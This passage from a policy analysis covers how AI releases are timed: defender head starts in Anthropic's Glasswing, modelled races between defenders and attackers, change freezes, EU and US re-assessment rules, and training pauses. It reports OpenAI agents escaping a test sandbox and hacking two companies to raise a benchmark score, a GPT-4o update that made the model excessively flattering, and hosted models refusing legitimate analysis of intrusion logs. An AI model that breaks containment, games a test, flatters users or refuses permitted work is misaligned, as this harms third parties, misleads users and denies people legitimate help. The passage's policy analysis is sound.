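The head start worked as intended for Firefox, since Mozilla controls its own code and has staff to repair it. The results were much weaker for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned more than a thousand open-source projects and reported the flaws it found to their maintainers. The May figures below come from Anthropic's progress report and from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

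| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog of unpatched flaws roughly tripled. A flaw counts as patched once maintainers release a fix, though many users may not have installed it.

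Anthropic said the numbers were low in May because much of the usual 90 days remained, maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who check and repair flaws were already overloaded. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. By November those 90 days had passed for the early reports. Finding flaws had become easy, and human labour now limited how many anyone could fix.

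Outside critics doubt even these figures. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data they couldn't check (Schneier 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, compared with 629 on its dashboard. VulnCheck has a commercial interest because it sells information about software flaws, but anyone can compare the two counts.

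Maintainers also rated the flaws as less severe than Claude did. Among flaws that both had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, according to Garrity (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 of them by early November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported that 19 of those 34 were not vulnerabilities. When volunteers have to check many false alarms, they have less of the head start left to fix real flaws.

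Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. As with GPT-2, supporters can take the low count as a sign that defenders acted first, while critics can take it as a sign that the flaws were never very useful to attackers.

### Commey's race between defenders and attackers

Commey offers a way to estimate the chance that a head start works. It treats the window as a race that defenders win only if they deploy protection before attackers obtain a substitute for the model and before the public release. The chance of winning is:

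μ/(μ+λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

Here μ is the defenders' deployment rate per year, λ is the rate at which sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute, and τ is the length of the window in years. Attackers might build a substitute, steal one, copy a hosted model's answers or download a rival's weights. A rate of 2.5 means an average wait of 1/2.5 years, or about five months. The first part of the formula is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers if the window never closed. The second part is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

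With Commey's illustrative values, μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, defenders need about five months on average and attackers about a year. The first part of the formula is then 0.72. For a 30-day window, τ is 0.082, so the second part is 0.25 and the product of the two is about 18%. The table gives the results for other windows and for cases where either side works twice as fast.

| Window | Illustrative values | Defenders twice as fast (μ = 5) | Attackers twice as fast (λ = 1.9) |
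|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 9% | 17% | 9% |
| 30 days | 18% | 33% | 17% |
| 90 days | 42% | 65% | 38% |
| One year | 70% | 84% | 56% |

The value of a head start of a month or less depends heavily on how fast defenders work and hardly at all on how fast attackers do, because attackers rarely finish that soon. Funding maintainers to write and test patches would therefore do more for a 30-day head start than stricter secrecy around the model. The attackers' speed matters much more when the head start lasts a year.

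A long window can still do little good. In another of Commey's cases, defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and attackers need three months (λ = 4). A one-year window then succeeds only 11% of the time, and extending it forever would barely help, because the maximum success rate is one in nine.

All of these rates are unmeasured assumptions. The formula describes a single typical deployment and leaves out faulty patches and leaks from the selected defenders. It assumes that defenders who have not yet finished have the same chance of finishing each day, including the first. Defenders have to write, test and install real patches, so the figures for 14 and 30 days are probably too high.

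Data from Glasswing give a rough check on the defenders' rate. At μ = 2.5, maintainers would by 2 November have fixed about 1,080 of the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. They had released 629 patches by that date, including patches for flaws reported later. Some reports were false alarms and some patches probably went uncounted, but open-source maintainers appear to be slower than Commey's example assumes. A company such as Mozilla may well be faster.

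The attackers' rate is harder to check. Commey cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months in 2025. This gap measures how long an open-weight substitute takes to appear, but attackers may need longer to put it to use, or may steal a closed model sooner. The trend still suggests that head starts are losing value.

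### When a head start beats other kinds of release

Society has more at stake than whether defenders win the race, so Commey also compares four policies under many sets of assumptions. A developer could keep control of access permanently, give defenders a window and then publish the weights, publish the weights at once with safeguards, or publish them at once with almost no safeguards. The comparison includes the benefits of wide access, harm from skilled attackers, misuse by casual ones, and the permanent drawback that nobody can recall published weights.

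The main simulation covered 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Publishing at once with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares depend on which combinations Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Permanent control came out best in 7.7% of cases when the inputs had narrower ranges and in 32.3% when they had wider ranges, just below the 33.4% for publishing at once with safeguards.

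At Commey's central values, the window does best when casual misuse is fairly high and wide access still has large benefits. There is little reason to wait if misuse is low, and permanent control does better if misuse is severe and skilled attackers are slow to find a substitute. In many of the cases where the window did best, its margin was very small. The best window at the central values was 1.72 years, close to the simulation's two-year maximum, and Commey warns against reading it as a recommendation.

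Landolt and colleagues model the problem differently and reach a more favourable conclusion. In their game, a developer first chooses how long to keep its new AI model from attackers. Attackers and defenders then race week by week over one to three flaws, and each step succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI model they have. After a patch ships, it takes another nine weeks for everyone to install it, and attackers can study the patch to build an exploit.

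They estimate that defenders with Mythos Preview need about ten weeks on average to find a flaw and ship a patch. Attackers need about seven weeks to find the flaw and build an exploit with the same model, but nearly twelve with the older Opus 4.6. Attackers therefore usually finish first when both sides have Mythos Preview, but a head start could give defenders a fair chance of patching the flaw in time. For two flaws, the best head start was 24 weeks, which cut the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release. When the team varied the estimates of what each model could do, a head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of draws, depending on which pair of models it compared.

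That range is less certain than it sounds. The probabilities came from a panel of five simulated experts, all running on the same AI model, GPT-5.1. The researchers also chose the value for the cost of delay, which heavily affects the best window. With one flaw instead of two, the best window fell to 12 weeks. The researchers say their model identifies a good strategy, not a precise duration.

More importantly, attackers in this game stay a full generation behind until the developer lets them catch up, because they cannot steal the new model or switch to a rival's. Commey's formula accounts for those possibilities, and at its illustrative values a 168-day window succeeds about 58% of the time. However, it leaves out the risk that attackers learn about a flaw from its patch, which Landolt and colleagues include. Patching speed matters greatly in both approaches. In the game, the defenders'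 ability to write and test patches affected the outcome more than any of the attackers' abilities.

### Defenders left off the list

Every head start also delays the defenders who don't get one. Sophisticated attackers may have spies, money and stolen accounts, whereas a hospital's security team has to wait for the public release. In Commey's example, attackers take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and excluded defenders take 1.43 years. When attackers are faster, restricting the model gives them an advantage over those defenders. The restriction may still be worthwhile, because an immediate release also equips casual attackers, who have almost no other way to get such a model.

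The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face shows how restrictions can hinder legitimate work. The company's staff tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff did the analysis with an open-weight model on their own machines instead. The refusals came from safeguards on hosted models, not from a head-start window, but either restriction would have left an organisation without its own hardware unable to do the analysis.

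Supporters of head starts have a good reply for widely shared software. When Linux maintainers fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people who have never heard of the programme. It therefore matters more that the list includes those who write software than those who run it. A head start helps less with custom systems that nobody on the list maintains, and with organisations that install updates slowly. Attackers can learn from a patch where the flaw was, and with a model that can write an exploit in half an hour, slow organisations may be in more danger for a while after the fix than before it.

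Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told IT Brew in *Anthropic's Glasswing spreads its wings* that it remains a "huge, open question" how much organisations with fewer resources will gain. She also asked whether AI companies should decide who gets access. Having the government choose, as it partly did with GPT-5.6, changes who decides but doesn't help the organisations left out. Adding 150 organisations in June helped somewhat, but wider access also means a model can leak from more places.

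### Ending the window on milestones

Commey argues that the length of a window should depend on what defenders have achieved. Suitable milestones include tested patches, protected systems, coverage of important open-source software, and help for organisations that cannot deploy fixes alone. This approach is attractive because a fixed date can pass before anything has been repaired.

Glasswing suggests that such milestones would be hard to meet. If Anthropic had promised to wait until maintainers patched 90% of the flaws it reported, it would have moved further from that target all summer, because reports were arriving seven times as fast as patches. The company instead made wider access depend on safeguards. By late May, shortly before the company released Fable 5, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 most serious flaws it had reported. A better milestone would cover a fixed list of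 serious, confirmed flaws, so that new discoveries could not delay it, and would count installed patches as well as released ones.

Milestones alone also remove the pressure that Arora, Telang and Xu thought essential, because selected defenders who enjoy having a better model than their competitors would have no reason to hurry. The developer's incentives could either shorten or lengthen the head start. Landolt and colleagues expect companies to cut windows short because delay costs them sales, while Commey points out that controlled access can protect a company's revenue and give it a reason to restrict a model for too long.

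The more workable rule would combine milestones that can end the window early with a final date on which it ends unless somebody justifies an extension. Commey would also have developers reconsider their plans whenever a comparable foreign model appears, running costs fall sharply or defenders fail to deploy the fixes they promised. The final date matters less for a hosted model, because the developer can withhold only the dangerous skill, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A developer that plans to publish weights cannot do this if skilled users can remove the safeguards, so from that date those users could exploit any flaw that is still unpatched.

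## The case for freezing changes and re-assessing modified models

A review period and a head-start window both end at release, so neither covers the changes developers go on making to hosted models for months afterwards. A model that passed every test can behave differently a day later because someone fine-tuned it, connected a new tool or rewrote its standing instructions. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it had released almost a year earlier, then withdrew the update within days because it made the model excessively flattering.

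A change freeze or a deadline for re-assessment could cover such updates. The European Union, California and New York have rules about re-assessing modified models or reporting on them. None includes a freeze, so developers and their customers can choose whether to adopt one.

### When a freeze is worth the delay

The harm from a faulty update depends on how long the fault lasts and how much damage it does each day. Faults last longer when the people who would notice and repair them are on holiday. Some are hard to trace even when everyone is working, as the Claude Code problems were. A freeze also protects customers' testing. If a bank spends a month checking how a model summarises loan files, a later change to the model can make that work worthless.

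A calculation with made-up numbers shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose an update has a 5% chance of containing a serious fault, which the developer would normally take two days to find and reverse, but eight days over the holidays. Waiting until staff return then avoids six days of faulty behaviour in one case out of twenty, or 0.3 days on average. If the update is ready on 10 December, a freeze until 5 January loses 26 days of its benefits. The wait is therefore worthwhile only if a day of the fault does at least about 87 times as much harm as a day of the update does good. For a three-day freeze over Christmas, the harm would need to be only ten times as large as the good.

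A ratio of 87 is plausible for an update that makes answers slightly friendlier, but much less plausible for one that closes a dangerous gap in the safeguards. A sensible freeze is therefore short and exempts repairs. The ratio also changes on days when errors do more harm than usual. For example, a chatbot that gives people the wrong closing time for polling stations does far more harm on election day than a month earlier.

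The main objection to a freeze is that it also delays repairs, especially of faults that don't qualify as emergencies. People keep finding new ways around a frozen model's safeguards, and if the developer has published the freeze dates, they know when the developer will be slowest to respond. Updates pile up in the meantime, and a later section covers what happens when developers release them all at once.

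Business customers can already get a milder kind of freeze. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer dated versions of their models, so a customer can choose to keep using one version while the developer improves the next, and nobody else has to wait for a repair. But a dated version mainly guarantees that the weights stay the same. It would not have protected customers from the 2025 bugs in Anthropic's serving software, it lasts only until the developer retires it, and it does little for people who use an ordinary chat app.

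### Elections and examinations

The best-known calendar restrictions in AI have limited releases or features and left developers free to change the weights. In March 2024, OpenAI's chief technology officer Mira Murati was asked about Sora, the company's video generator. She told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI would not release anything it lacked confidence in where elections were concerned. OpenAI released Sora to the public on 9 December, 34 days after the US presidential election. The election may not have decided that date, since another OpenAI executive also mentioned safety work and a shortage of computing power. OpenAI also held back Voice Engine, which can copy a voice from a 15-second recording, partly because of the risks in an election year.

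Other companies kept their products available but restricted what the products could do. Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering many questions about elections and pointed users to its search engine instead. Midjourney blocked its image generator from making pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump ahead of the 2024 US presidential election. Both companies could still retrain their models while these restrictions were in place.

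The most precisely timed restriction came during China's university entrance exam, the gaokao. About 13.4 million candidates registered for the June 2025 exam. Bloomberg reported that Tencent and Moonshot turned off photo recognition in their chatbots, Yuanbao and Kimi, during exam hours so that candidates could not photograph a question and get an answer. Some other chatbots refused to answer questions from exam papers.

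| Restriction | What the company restricted | Could it still change the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Sora and Voice Engine, 2024 | General release | Yes |
| Google's Gemini, from 2023 | Answers about elections | Yes |
| Midjourney, 2024 | Images of two candidates | Yes |
| Chinese chatbots, June 2025 | Photo recognition and exam answers, during exam hours | Yes |

The Chinese companies turned off photo recognition for a few hours during the gaokao and could still change everything else. This is close to the opposite of a change freeze, which keeps every ability and forbids changes. A strict freeze would have prohibited the measure that protected the exam, because turning off a feature changes the product. A freeze around an election or examination therefore needs an exception that lets developers add temporary restrictions and remove them afterwards.

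The closest analogy to an election freeze comes from advertising. Since 2020 Meta has blocked new political adverts in the United States in the last week before major elections. Adverts already running may continue, but advertisers can't make most edits. The aim is to stop new claims from appearing when opponents have no time to answer them. A similar argument might apply to a chatbot that millions of voters consult, because researchers would have little time to discover that an update had changed its political answers. However, a chatbot needs security repairs, unlike an advert.

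### Europe's clocks for new and modified models

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models that could cause harm across society. The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it. Since companies reserve computing power well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the number of operations before pre-training starts. A company that decided on 1 March to train a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have to notify the Commission by 15 March, perhaps months before it had a model to test.

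That notification does not start a review period like the American one. Most of the detail on timing is in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), which developers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must finalise their general safety framework within four weeks of notifying, and at least two weeks before release. They must give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report on the model itself by the day of release. If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one, which might therefore arrive three weeks after the model's release.

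The Commission defines a model broadly enough that a developer can't escape these duties by renaming it. A model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and anything the same developer does to it later, including fine-tuning, counts as part of the same model. The developer doesn't have to notify the Commission again after each update, but it must keep assessing and reducing risks for as long as the model is in use.

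Under the code, this continuing duty applies when there is a material change in what the model can do, what it tends to do, or what tools and systems it can reach. If a planned change undermines the developer's earlier argument that the risk was acceptable, the developer must repeat the full risk assessment and update its report before making the change available. The code specifically mentions further training, new tools and extra computing power for answering requests, so it can cover changes that don't alter the model's weights. As part of the same duty, signatories also run lighter tests, often automated, at points they choose, such as after a certain time or amount of training.

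Developers must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. This deadline doesn't apply if the model hasn't changed in any relevant way since the last report, the developer will release a more capable model within a month, or the model counts as at least as safe as a suitable comparison model. Updated reports must reach the AI Office within five business days. Georgetown University's CSET judges that the chapter's requirements go far beyond current industry practice.

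The six-month clock may matter less than it appears to, because developers replace their best models quickly. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra only 69 days after GPT-5.6. Each new model needs its own assessment, so the newest one rarely goes six months without a report. An older model can drop out of the "most capable" group while millions of people still use it. From then on, only the material-change condition applies to it, and the developer is the first to judge whether a change qualifies.

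### Modifications by another company

A different rule applies when someone other than the original developer changes a model. The Commission treats the modifier as the provider of a new model, with a provider's legal duties, if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For an original trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

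The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the one-third share. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm update, refers to guidelines on general-purpose models with two different dates in 2026, so a company near the threshold should check for a newer text. The Commission has acknowledged that few modifications come close to the threshold, and says the test is mainly meant for a time when companies spend more on modifying models. It limits a new provider's documentation duties to the modification.

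The one-third test is easy to apply, but it measures computation, and a change that takes little computation can have a large effect. Someone might remove the safeguards from an open-weight model with far less than 1% of the original training computation. Since the test is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that such a change significantly increased systemic risk. But most people who modify models will see that they are far below the threshold and assume that the rule doesn't apply to them.

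The AI Act also has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. As CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains, someone whose changes make a system high-risk may become its new provider. A general-purpose model could become high-risk without further training if a company starts using it to choose whom to hire.

In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for many high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, and for safety components in regulated products to 2 August 2028. According to Mayer Brown, systems already in service on those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although the position of public authorities is less clear. This exemption spares companies from rebuilding old systems at once, but it also gives them a reason to freeze a mediocre system, because improving it could bring it under the rules.

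### Modified models in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The state's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law sets no waiting period between publishing the report and releasing the model.

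California leaves the meaning of "substantially modified" largely to the developers. Each large developer describes in its published framework how it decides that a change is big enough for a new report. This makes some sense, because lawmakers would struggle to write a definition that suited every kind of change. But it also lets a company that wants to release an update decide how big an update must be to require a new report. Anthropic used the same phrase when it proposed that developers update their system cards whenever they substantially modify a model.

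New York's RAISE Act has the same trigger. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 that closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The transparency section, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. A large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. A definition a company wrote itself can therefore still bind it. However, both states let a developer revise its framework and publish the new text and its reasons up to 30 days later. A company could loosen its definition, release an update that would have needed a report under the old one, and only then publish the change and its reasons.

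Both laws also have clocks, though these do not force anyone to retest a modified model.

| Duty | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the safety framework | Every year | Every year |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the state agrees to |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |

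The three-monthly summaries matter because a developer that fine-tunes a model purely for its own staff doesn't have to publish a transparency report. Under the definitions reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), "deploying" a model means making it available to someone outside the company. Any assessment the developer makes of catastrophic risk from its staff's use of the model should still appear in the next summary, which goes to the state and not to the public. New York's law also requires a disclosure statement that developers renew every two years, but according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), it covers owners and contact details, not changes to a model.

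Fine-tuning can also bring a model under both laws for the first time, because computing power used for later training counts towards the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations is just below the threshold. If its developer adds 2 × 10²³ operations with each update, five updates bring the total to exactly 10²⁶, and the sixth takes the model over the threshold and makes it a frontier model.

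### Anthropic's assessment intervals

Before any of these laws applied, Anthropic promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in "effective compute", even during training. Effective compute combines the amount of computation with improvements in how efficiently a developer uses it. Because that measure could miss gains from fine-tuning and new tools, the company also promised to run the tests every three months.

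The next major version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), took effect on 15 October 2024. It kept the fourfold trigger but replaced the three-month interval with six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic explained that the three-month interval had made its teams prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes this explanation and a critic who called the new rule weaker. The policy said Anthropic would "routinely" check whether an assessment was due, but the critic wanted a plain promise of a full assessment at least every six months.

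In a comment on another critical post, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team disputed this reading. They admitted that earlier tests had considerably underestimated what the models could do, but said this was unlikely to matter because the models were so far from the danger thresholds. That admission gives some support to the longer interval, since shallow tests can keep missing the same ability even when they are run every three months. The case for a longer interval weakens as models approach a threshold, because a smaller unnoticed improvement between tests could then take a model past it.

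Anthropic replaced this system on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes as a substantial update. According to *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, the company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on its models' capabilities, how they could cause harm and the company's safeguards. Outside experts must review the reports in certain circumstances. Anthropic says that since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees its public mission, has been able to request such a review and approve the reviewers. By July the policy had reached version 3.4, which still centred on Risk Reports (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026)).

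The 2024 rule based re-testing on how much a particular model had changed since its last full test. The new interval follows the calendar and covers the company's models together. Outsiders can check it more easily because they can see whether a report has appeared, whereas only Anthropic could calculate a fourfold rise in effective compute. An interval of up to six months is long for a company that releases models as often as Anthropic does, so the rule's effectiveness depends heavily on what the company tests between reports.

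### Pre-approved changes to medical devices

Regulators of medical software have faced the same problem for longer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices before sale, and the maker normally has to apply again if it later changes a device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For software that improves with new data, this could mean an application for every useful update. In December 2022 Congress wrote an alternative into law, the predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes the changes it plans to make and the FDA reviews them together with the device.

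In its guidance, the FDA asks the maker for a plan with three parts. The first lists the specific changes the maker intends to make. The second describes how it will collect data, retrain the software, test it and deliver the update, including the results each version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and in combination. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. The ordinary rules apply to any change outside the plan.

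For example, software that looks for bleeding in brain scans might have a plan that allows its maker to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided that each version still finds at least 95% of bleeds in a fixed set of test images. The maker could release an update that scores 96% the same day, but couldn't release one that scores 93% under the plan, however long it waited. Using the software to look for tumours would need a new application, because the plan can't give the device a new purpose. Release under the plan therefore depends on conditions that the regulator approves in advance, and the plan itself sets no timetable for re-assessment.

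The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems contain a similar idea. A system must pass a conformity assessment before sale. A change that the provider planned and evaluated in that original assessment does not count as a substantial modification.

Frontier models make this approach harder. A brain-scan program does one task with a measurable error rate, while people use a general-purpose model for thousands of things its developer never listed. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature for frontier systems, so a regulator would have trouble saying which tests an update had to pass. A narrower plan might still work. A developer could get advance approval for training that makes a model refuse more weapons requests, as long as the model stayed within agreed limits on a fixed set of dangerous-capability tests. The plan would not cover giving the model new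 tools or longer unsupervised tasks.

### Ten small updates in six months

Suppose a large developer releases a hosted model on 4 January 2027 after a full assessment. The developer has signed the EU code and has customers in Europe, California and New York. The original training took 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Every 18 days the developer fine-tunes the model with another 2 × 10²³ operations, or 0.1% of the original, and releases the result. The tenth update goes out on day 180.

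None of the ten updates looks important on its own, but each raises the model's score on a test of finding software flaws by one percentage point, from 40% at release to 50% after the last. The developer argued in its EU report that the risk was acceptable as long as the score stayed below 48%. Under its framework for California and New York, a five-point rise counts as a substantial modification. The developer also follows Anthropic's 2024 clock, included here only for comparison.

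| Rule | Each update | The sum of the updates | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | Not triggered | Not triggered, because it is still the same model | Not triggered |
| EU one-third test | Does not apply to the original developer | Does not apply | Not triggered |
| EU code, updated report | Not triggered by one point alone | Triggered by the eighth update, when the score reaches 48% | Due six months after the last report, unless an exception applies |
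| California and New York, transparency report | Not triggered by one point alone | Triggered by the fifth update or never, depending on the comparison | Not triggered |
| California and New York, internal-use summary | Not triggered | Not triggered | Due every three months |
| Anthropic's 2024 policy | Not triggered | Not triggered by computation, which rises by only 1% | Triggered after six months of accumulated fine-tuning |

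The entry for California and New York depends on which earlier version the developer compares each update with, which neither law specifies. If it uses the version just before, the difference is always one point and the developer never has to publish another report. If it uses the last version it fully assessed, the fifth update reaches the five-point limit on day 90. After a new assessment, the tenth reaches it again on day 180. A company could adopt either method in its framework, and the first would let a model change almost without limit as long as it changed slowly.

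The EU code works better in this example because the developer stated in advance what would undermine its argument. The developer can't release the eighth update, due on day 144, until it has repeated the full assessment and updated its report. The updated report restarts the six-month clock. If the score had stalled at 47%, the developer would still have needed a new report after six months, as long as the model remained among its most capable and no exception applied.

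The results would differ if an outside company had made the same ten updates to an open-weight model. The company would have used a total of 1% of the original training computation, far below the one-third test. Even if the Commission added successive modifications together, the ten updates would have to use an average of more than 3.3% each to meet that test. The ten-point rise in hacking skill would probably go unreported unless the Commission decided that the change in risk was significant in itself.

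Ten changes to the system prompt would use no training computation, so neither the one-third test nor Anthropic's fourfold trigger could detect them. The EU code could still apply if the new instructions materially changed what the model did, and the two state laws could apply if the developer's framework counted prompts as part of the model.

Requiring a full assessment for every update would close most of these gaps but would delay releases. If an assessment took three weeks, the developer could not keep to an 18-day schedule. It would have to combine updates, and would have a reason to postpone small safety improvements that weren't worth three weeks of testing. A better rule would require the developer to run quick automated tests on each update and compare the results with those of the last fully assessed version. It would require a full assessment once the total change passed a stated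 limit or six months had gone by. Urgent safety repairs could go out immediately, provided the developer completed the same quick tests within a few days.

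## The case for pausing training for a set time

The rules described so far apply mainly to models that developers have already trained. Supporters of a pause think these rules often come too late, because a model can do harm while its developer is still building or testing it.

Supporters of a pause point mainly to the Hugging Face intrusion. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The model mainly responsible was meant only for internal research, so a review before release, a head-start window or a freeze on models in use would not have stopped the attack. Altman said the incident forced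 OpenAI to pause its own training.

The damage was small, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei warned that more skilled agents with the same faults could do far more. He worried that within six to twelve months a group of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

The incident is good evidence that harm can come before release, but weaker evidence for a pause in training, because OpenAI had already trained the agents and was testing them. Better isolation of the test computers might have been enough to prevent the harm. A pause would mainly have kept OpenAI from building stronger agents until it had fixed its test environment.

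Another argument for pausing training is that a developer can use an unreleased model to help build its successor, so delaying a release need not slow progress at all. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that in November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If that feedback grows stronger, companies will make the most important decisions about pace internally, months before any release.

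### Fixed pauses, conditional pauses and a slower pace

People who call for a "pause" or a "slowdown" can mean different things. A fixed pause ends on a set date, whatever anyone has learned by then. A conditional pause lasts until developers or governments meet some requirement. Under an agreed slower pace, training continues, but each advance takes longer.

Suppose the next model is due in three months and a serious safety problem will take nine months to solve. A six-month pause delays the model to month nine, just in time. If the problem takes a year, the model arrives three months too early. A conditional pause would last until the problem was solved, which might never happen. Developers working at a third of their normal speed would also finish in month nine, and they could study partly trained models along the way.

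In a well-known conditional proposal, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. *Coordinated Pausing* would instead have developers stop when tests find dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause development if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities, though that wording doesn't settle the difficult question of how dangerous is sufficient.

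### The March 2023 letter

The best-known call for a fixed pause also came from FLI. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on 22 March 2023, it asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers.

Nine days later, FLI explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause would cover only the largest training runs, perhaps defined by the amount of computation. Other research and the use of existing products could continue. FLI chose six months partly because that was "not long enough for others to 'catch-up'", but it conceded that the work it wanted done, such as setting up oversight of powerful systems, would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It hoped that a pause would at least get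 companies talking and build political will.

FLI's precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference. Scientists had halted some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and at Asilomar they agreed on rules for resuming them. The analogy has an important weakness because, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* observes, commercial rivals rarely show the restraint that scientific rivals may be capable of.

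No company had paused by September 2023, according to MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023). The researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell had opposed the letter because they thought it ignored present misuse of AI in favour of hypothetical future threats, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

Amodei, who didn't sign FLI's letter, still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He compares studying the risks of advanced AI on that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This objection is fair for technical research, but it doesn't apply to FLI's case for oversight, which governments could have started building without better models.

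FLI's reason for choosing six months has since become less convincing. *Data Insights*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, trailed closed models in cyber skills by six to seven months. If American companies alone had paused for six months, they could have lost most of that lead.

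### The July 2026 statement

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop frontier development so that society and safety research could keep up. It added that several companies in several countries would have to stop together under rules they could verify (Geo News, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, 2026).

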